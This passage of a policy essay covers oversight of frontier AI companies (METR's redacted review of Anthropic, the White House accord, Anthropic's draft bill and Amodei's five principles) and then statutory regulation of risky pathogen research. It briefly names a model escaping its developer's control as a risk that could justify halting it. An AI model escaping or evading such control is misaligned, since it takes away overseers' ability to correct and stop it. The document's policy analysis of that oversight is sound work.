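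A company can also change its own voluntary commitments. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would define the safety standards for one level of risk before its models reached the level below. In 2025 it released a model under the lower level's protections without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that it had since defined the capability thresholds. It is reasonable to change a policy as the technology develops, but the company alone decides whether a change improves the policy or weakens it.

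The next agreement with the White House was meant to add outside checks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

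The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Officials have since added dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire an auditor by the end of the month and will aim for the board committees to meet by January 31, 2027. This is more than the 2023 scheme had, but independent audits made no clear difference at American chemical plants, where companies also set their own targets.

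### METR's access to Anthropic

The best evidence on outside review that companies consent to comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models. It has been willing to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

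From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic supplied internal test scores, computing figures and staff surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

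METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could publish its overall conclusions, state that there were redactions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Its findings did depend on that evidence.

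Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. The second reason is much like the NSABB's reason for wanting to withhold the methods in the H5N1 papers, and it may well be right. But here the company under review decided what to withhold, and it had a commercial interest in withholding it.

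Even so, the public learned things that outsiders could not have found in published documents. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reviewers at the lowest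 of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

Anthropic compared this to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. But banks can't dismiss those inspectors, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies by September 2026 and planned to compel executives to testify, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

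### The 2026 proposals for legal powers

Anthropic had been asking for binding rules since June, when it published a framework for regulating the most advanced AI. On October 16 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

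Even then, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that other harms, such as fraud, would not count. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

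Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. His comments, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, include the best defence of the draft's weak powers, that a president might use strong ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the company would rewrite the section on state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

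On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger plan. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks when they start to train a model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- A government agency or an approved outsider would test and audit models, and officials could block training or use as well as release.
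- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop a model whose safety and security did not match its abilities.

States could go further in most areas, and companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

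The table compares these proposals with the accord and the FRONTIER Act. The bill's details come from amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

| Measure | Outside checks | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed evaluators for the very largest developers | Officials, by emergency order | Bill before the House |
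| White House accord (September) | An external auditor | Only the company | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft |
| Amodei's plan (November) | Official or approved testers, and evaluators inside companies | Officials, under set procedures | Outline |

Amodei's plan covers training and internal use, so officials would not have to wait for finished work the way the NSABB did with the H5N1 papers.

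Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, said that slowing down was not enough (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Others suspect the companies of writing rules that they already follow and that smaller rivals can't afford. AI Central made this charge against the leading companies' safety campaign in general, but it is weaker against Anthropic's June framework, which would exempt any developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

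A more practical objection is that a company could satisfy the rules only on paper. The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that even well-meaning laboratories have not given evaluators everything that employees see.

Anthropic's own behaviour suggests how much a law would add. The company is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new top model to improve the next one, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A company that cared only about winning would not accept these delays. But a company that waits alone falls behind, so it can wait longer if its rivals have to wait too. The DNA companies that want mandatory screening are in the same position.

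None of this is law. The Congress elected in November may be more supportive of AI legislation, but President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

### A few companies and no grants

AI differs from biology in some ways that make it easier to regulate. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, whereas thousands of laboratories can work with pathogens. If each of the accord's six signatories had as many resident evaluators as Anthropic, there would be 36 evaluators in total, so continuous inspection would be cheap. Australia's gene technology regulator, by contrast, inspects only a small share of the facilities it oversees each year.

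The same concentration makes each company more powerful. A university biologist can't easily lobby Congress, but Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The companies also know far more about their models than any official does. Unlike nuclear operators, they compete by keeping secrets.

Public funding is the larger difference, because the leading AI companies don't need grants. A government can refuse to buy from a company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but losing a customer threatens an AI company much less than losing NIH funding threatens a medical school. Without funding conditions, there are few ways to hold a company to its promises short of passing a law. Outside evaluators have begun to help, but only where a company gives them access.

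The number of companies may not stay small either. In its framework, Anthropic expects the computing power needed to build a dangerous model to fall, so it proposes reviewing the framework's thresholds at least once a year. If the computing power needed falls far enough, a regulator designed for a handful of companies will face a field much more like biology, with many small developers, but will have no grants to withhold from them.

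## Should a statutory regulator cover all research? The proposals and arguments

The US government can withhold grants from most biologists who work with pathogens, so it has more influence over them than over AI companies. Several groups think this influence is not enough and have proposed new bodies to oversee risky research. The proposals differ most in how they treat laboratories that take no public money.

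### Four proposals

GAO's proposal for a single federal body is the most modest. As GAO words it, the body would assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but would not license anyone, so it could discover a dangerous private project and have no power to stop it.

In 2024 a group of biosafety and policy specialists proposed a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency with much broader powers. It would take over the select agent programme, import permits, and the rules on shipping infectious material and on laboratory animals. It would also oversee research regardless of who funded it. The agency would fund studies of safety methods but no high-risk biology, so it would not be overseeing dangerous experiments it had funded itself.

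In January 2025, Snyder and colleagues at Texas A&M University proposed a similar authority. A panel within the authority would review any project that might create a pandemic pathogen. Institutions would review other dual-use research themselves, and the authority could overrule them only in extreme circumstances.

The fourth proposal is a Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act (S. 854). It would create a board whose decisions bind federal funders, but only for research that the government pays for.

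| Proposal | Powers | Coverage | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's single body | Evaluates combined risk | High-containment laboratories, including private ones | Left open | Left open |
| National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Makes rules, inspects and enforces | All US life-science research | Separate from research funders | Existing programmes' budgets, plus new money |
| Texas A&M authority | Makes rules, registers, inspects, reviews and penalises | All US research, and US-funded work abroad | Reports to the president; separate from research funders | No total in its executive summary |
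| S. 854 | Approves or refuses funding and sets minimum safeguards | High-risk research with federal money | Independent agency; the president can remove members only for cause | Up to $30 million a year |

The $30 million is about 157 times the estimated cost of the NSABB, but it is small compared with the harm a laboratory-caused pandemic could do. If such a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the board would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1 in 33,000. This calculation leaves out what universities would spend on compliance and the value of any good research the board blocked, either of which could easily exceed the board's budget.

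### How the Risky Research Review Act would work

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would require anyone seeking federal money for life-science research to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work is high-risk. The term covers experiments that may make a high-consequence pathogen more transmissible or virulent, and other dual-use research of concern with such pathogens. The funding agency would check the answer and send high-risk proposals to the board, which would have 120 days to decide by majority vote.

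The board would have nine members: five scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director, who must also be a distinguished scientist. It could have up to 25 staff. An applicant who knowingly lied would face proceedings that could end in a ban on federal funding. An agency employee who knowingly broke the rules on checking applicants' answers would permanently lose any security clearance.

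This would fix several of the NSABB's weaknesses. The board would see projects before they began and could refuse them, and it would not have to wait for officials to consult it. Agencies would have to notify it at least 30 days before every life-science award, so it could also choose to review proposals that the applicant and the agency had both judged harmless. It might struggle to use that power well, because if agencies made, for illustration, 20,000 such awards a year, each staff member would receive 800 notices.

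The bill's timetable also leaves a gap of up to 90 days in which nobody could approve high-risk research, even in an emergency. From 180 days after enactment, agencies could not fund such research without the board's approval, but the section that lets the board approve anything takes effect only after 270 days.

The Senate homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025, according to the AAMC bulletin *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The committee had backed an earlier version by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024 (AAMC, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*). S. 854 went on the Senate calendar on September 17, 2025, and the matching House bill had gone to committee in March (GovInfo, 2025). In August 2026 the bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed S. 854 as awaiting floor action. Like the DNA screening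 bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027.

### Does the risk depend on who pays?

A virus that escapes from a company lab can spread as far as one from a university lab. Few people dispute this, even among the virologists who oppose other new rules.

The government's reasoning also supports full coverage. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, defended the July 2026 policy by saying there are "categories of research too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If an experiment is too risky to pursue, it is odd to leave it legal when the funding is private.

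Some virologists reply that their field already has plenty of rules. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire aimed at AI companies, Rasmussen (2026) wrote of virologists, "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks." This fairly describes a university laboratory with federal grants. It fits a privately funded company working with an unlisted pathogen less well, because no federal rule would require the company to justify the experiment.

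A better reply is that governments have a special responsibility for what they pay for. A funder can turn down a doubtful project without showing that nobody should do it, while a law against private research needs a stronger justification. This argument is persuasive for borderline cases but much less so for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because the people at risk never agreed to it. Companies also appear to run few such experiments, so the argument supports a law that covers everyone but applies only to a narrow class of experiments.

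### Should funders police their own grants?

Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, argued in the New York Times in August 2026 for a binding standard that neither scientists nor their funders would write or enforce. Without one, Chan wrote, safety depends too much on "the good behavior of individuals". The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the essay. La Nación published it in Spanish as *Advertencia de una experta*.

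One of Chan's examples is a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where a worker found a large hole in a protective suit in 2025. Investigators concluded that someone had made it deliberately, but could not establish who. They found other serious safety violations, which Chan thinks would probably not have been discovered without the apparent sabotage. The laboratory closed for almost six months.

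The main reply is that a funder has reason to care about the benefits of research as well as the risks. People will blame an independent safety agency for an accident, but hardly anyone will blame it for blocking research that would have led to a vaccine. S. 854 has a modest safeguard against this bias toward refusal, because the board would have to notify Congress each time it refused a project.

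The conflict of interest is real, and NIH's handling of the EcoHealth grant shows that a funder can also be slow. But the board proposed in S. 854 would remove the conflict without regulating private research. These problems therefore support having an independent overseer, but don't by themselves justify one that covers all research.

### One agency in place of eight programmes

Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programmes with a core role in biological safety and security, spread over four agencies and two departments. They argue that this arrangement is expensive, confuses scientists and still leaves gaps. Scientists can now get several answers to the same question, and a single agency could give them one.

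Wolinetz (2024), who once ran the NIH office responsible for biosafety policy, makes the best case for the present arrangement in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*. She told senators that the American system is arguably the most rigorous in the world for pathogen research, and that some of its parts exist for security and others for safety. The NIH Guidelines have also changed dozens of times, and guidance is easier to change than regulations.

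A single agency could keep much of this flexibility. Snyder and colleagues propose that NIH and the CDC continue to write the technical guidance, and that laboratories be required to follow standards based on it only for the riskier work. Merging programmes into one agency would still be disruptive, and would remove the chance that one programme notices what another has missed.

The argument from simplicity does not support S. 854, because the bill would add a body without abolishing any. It would not remove the third-party review in the July 2026 policy. If that review and the bill's own review ran one after the other and each took the maximum time allowed, a project would wait 210 days.

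### Definitions that are too broad or out of date

Lowen and colleagues point out that virulence is always relative to another strain, and warn that without clear definitions, even routine work to stop a laboratory strain from weakening might need federal review. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint about the July 2026 policy: "The definitions are broad, the penalty for violation is high". Wain-Hobson (2026), who quotes the society, dismisses its objections because most of the categories date from 2004.

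That reply is incomplete, because an old category can still be vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ.

Lists of agents are clearer but easier to sidestep. Wolinetz says the old policy's list of 15 encouraged "checkbox compliance", because a scientist working with any other pathogen could ignore the policy. She still credits it with making scientists stop and think about misuse, which decades of debate had not done.

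Every system, even a voluntary one, has to define what it covers. The advantage of a regulator is that one body can interpret the definition for everyone, publish its rulings and correct them. The S. 854 board would have the final say on what the bill's terms mean and could add a pathogen by majority vote, but the bill gives it no express power to remove a pathogen named in the text. Snyder and colleagues would let their proposed authority drop agents that no longer pose a significant risk, which seems a better design.

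### The cost to small laboratories

Some compliance costs are about the same for any laboratory. If a qualified safety officer costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 15% of a $1 million research budget but only 0.15% of a $100 million one. Lowen and colleagues warned that heavy regulatory requirements could lead poorer institutions to give up microbiology altogether.

Exempting small laboratories would be a poor solution, since the harm from an escaped virus does not depend on how many people the laboratory employs. It would be better to do some of the work for them. The July 2026 U.S. Government policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to set up a panel of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. A company with eight scientists, most of them on the same project, could hardly form such a panel from its own staff. Under the Texas A&M plan, an institution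 could ask the authority to carry out a dual-use review instead. The authority would also have a separate office to answer questions, and laboratories that followed its advice would have some legal protection.

A regulator could therefore cost a small laboratory less than the funding condition does, if Congress paid for enough reviewers. If it did not, small companies would be idle longest, because they have the fewest other projects to work on while they wait for review.

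### Research that moves abroad or goes unreported

Lowen and colleagues feared that while American microbiologists waited for permission, "other countries would move forward". Scientists who wanted fewer rules could also move abroad. Chan counts at least 53 maximum-containment laboratories in 22 countries. Only three countries with such laboratories have national policies on dual-use research, according to *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a RAND commentary by security specialists.

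Snyder and colleagues answer that Switzerland, Canada and Britain have stronger and more unified rules than the United States, and that scientists there are at least as productive. That productivity could have many other causes, so it does not show that regulation is harmless, but it makes a mass departure of scientists look unlikely. Moving a laboratory is also expensive, and most research would never need a special review.

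The risk is greater for the few projects that a regulator would refuse. The Texas A&M authority would cover all research inside the United States, but only American government-funded work abroad. A company could therefore lawfully take a refused project to a foreign subsidiary. Voluntary international standards are unlikely to fill this gap. RAND reports that none of the dozens of maximum-containment laboratories in one survey had signed up to the main standard, which dates from 2019.

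Scientists could also stay in the country and describe their work in blander terms to avoid regulation. Harsh penalties might encourage this, so Snyder and colleagues would treat most breaches as a chance to learn and reserve immediate penalties for deliberate or reckless ones. They would also track sales of products with few uses outside pathogen research, such as maximum-containment suits, to find unregistered laboratories.

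### Capture and politics

Companies have a reason to try to influence an agency with real power. Becky McClain, a former Pfizer scientist who supports Chan's proposal, told The Defender that the biotechnology industry "will obviously make obstacles to such regulations". Large companies might also adapt to the rules and use them against smaller rivals, as critics of mandatory DNA screening fear.

Others worry more about politicians. According to SEJ, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought officials intended the July 2026 policy to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson answered that NIH, which funds this research, would have no reason to want that.

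A statute offers some protection from sudden policy changes. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues that Congress should put biosecurity policy into law because a later president can quickly reverse an executive order. Universities that prepared for the short-lived 2024 policy may also favor a statute for its stability.

S. 854 would also limit a president's control over the board, but the limits would work only if courts upheld them. The president would choose members after considering names from both parties' leaders on two congressional committees, and would have to publish the reasons for removing anyone. No more than four members at a time could have past or present ties to five named parts of the government, including the NIH institute that funds most of this research.

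A president could get around them by leaving seats empty. No research stopped when the NSABB shrank to five members, because nobody needed its approval. If the S. 854 board had too few members to vote, federally funded high-risk research would stop. If a regulator had to license everyone, the same shortage would stop private research too.

Congress could let projects proceed if the regulator missed a deadline. In emergencies, S. 854 would let an agency fund the work temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days. For ordinary projects, such a rule would let the most dangerous work go ahead whenever the regulator was short of staff. Letting the remaining board members decide, or appointing temporary ones, would be safer.

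### Freedom of inquiry and trade secrets

Privately funded scientists have not agreed to the conditions that grant recipients accept. Limits on publishing are especially hard to justify and enforce. Wolinetz recalls that proposals to restrict papers ran into problems including open-records laws and the need for other scientists to check the results. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by licensing experiments instead of restricting papers.

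How much freedom is worth giving up depends partly on what the research achieves. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts including biosafety specialists warn that the July 2026 ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Chan knows of no vaccine or treatment in use that needed experiments of this kind. GAO's literature review found that the work had advanced scientific knowledge, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

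When the benefits are this uncertain, a licensing body has an advantage over a ban because it can approve the rare project that is worth the risk. In this respect, a statutory regulator could be more permissive than the present policy is towards federally funded scientists. Wain-Hobson wrote that "only utter fools underestimate microbes," and supporters of prohibition think the dangers make this debate unnecessary.

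Companies worry that an application would reveal their plans to competitors. S. 854 would require an annual public report listing the name and location of every organisation that proposed high-risk research. If a regulator covering all research copied this rule, companies would have a strong reason not to disclose their work. Snyder and colleagues would publish decisions only as far as privacy, security and commercial secrecy allow. The FDA already reviews secret products this way, so the problem looks manageable.

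### Narrower designs

Congress could also choose something between the present rules and a full regulator.

**Registration of all laboratories.** Every laboratory that handled anything but the mildest pathogens would have to tell the government where it was and what it held, but would not need permission to operate. Registration would be cheap and would provide a count of these laboratories, which nobody has now. As the Reedley case suggests, the rule would work best if suppliers had to check the register before selling a pathogen. The DNA screening bill, S. 3741, includes a possible first step. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), officials would have to review all federal biosecurity powers, plan how to close the gaps, and begin carrying out the plan as far as current law allows.

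If a regulator required licences only for the riskiest work, most laboratories would never need one. Suppose American companies ran 5,000 pathogen projects a year (an invented figure) and 2% needed a licence, which is within the range that NIH investigators found among their own projects. The regulator would then review about 100 projects a year. Scientists would still have to decide whether their own work needed a licence, so the regulator would need to check a random sample of the projects for which no one had sought one.

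**Confidential incident reporting.** American pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. NIH has proposed a similar system for laboratory near misses, but its draft policy would cover only institutions that NIH supports. Congress could open such a system to every laboratory and bar the use of reports in lawsuits, which NIH cannot do through its grants. This would help honest laboratories learn from one another, but it would do little to prevent projects that should not be started at all.

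**Compulsory insurance.** Congress could require any laboratory doing high-risk work to insure against an outbreak. For the hypothetical experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, $1 billion of cover would give the insurer an expected loss of $100,000. A premium of about that size would hardly deter a company that expected to gain $2 million. But if better containment cost $20,000 and halved the risk, requiring it would save the insurer $50,000. Insurance could therefore make laboratories safer, but it would rarely stop an experiment that was too dangerous to do at all.

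Registration and confidential reporting seem worth having whatever else Congress decides, because they would provide much of the missing evidence. But only licensing would let an outsider block a project before it starts.

### One company's project under three systems

Suppose a vaccine company with 30 employees and no federal funding plans to modify an animal virus that is not a select agent. The work has a substantial risk of making the virus spread more easily between people, and the modified virus could cause a pandemic.

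Under present federal rules, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan, and no federal official can refuse it for being too dangerous. If the virus comes from abroad, an official will consider whether the company can import it safely. A DNA supplier may ask who the customer is. If the work puts an employee in hospital, the company must tell the workplace safety agency. A journal editor may ask whether the experiment was wise, but by then the work will be over, as it was with horsepox and H5N1.

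S. 854 would not change any of this, because the company is not asking for federal money.

Under a regulator like the Texas A&M authority, the company would have to register and submit the plan before starting. A panel could reject the plan or require a safer method, and the company could appeal to a board that included outside experts. Inspectors could later check whether the company had kept to the agreed plan.

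The table shows how the answer changes if the company has some federal funding.

| The company's funding | Present rules | With S. 854 added | Full-coverage regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal money | No review, and no power to refuse | No change | Review before work starts, with power to refuse |
| A federal life-science grant for another project | The company must report the work once a year but may continue | No new power to refuse | Review before work starts, with power to refuse |
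| Federal money for this project | The funder must refuse | The board could also refuse; its approval would not lift the funding ban | Review before work starts, with power to refuse |

In the middle case, officials would learn more under the current policy, from July 2026, than under S. 854. The bill would require the company to answer only for the project it wanted the government to fund and for any work with select agents, and it could truthfully answer no to both questions. The current policy requires it to examine all its life-science research. If Congress passed S. 854 and a later president withdrew the policy, officials would no longer learn about this project.

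A full-coverage regulator would still miss some projects. Suppose that 80% of companies like this one register, 75% of those recognise that their project needs review, and the panel makes the right decision 80% of the time. The regulator would then correctly stop or change 48% of such projects. Supplier checks that raised registration to 95% would bring this to 57%. This is far from complete protection, but under the present rules a project stops only if the company itself gives it up.
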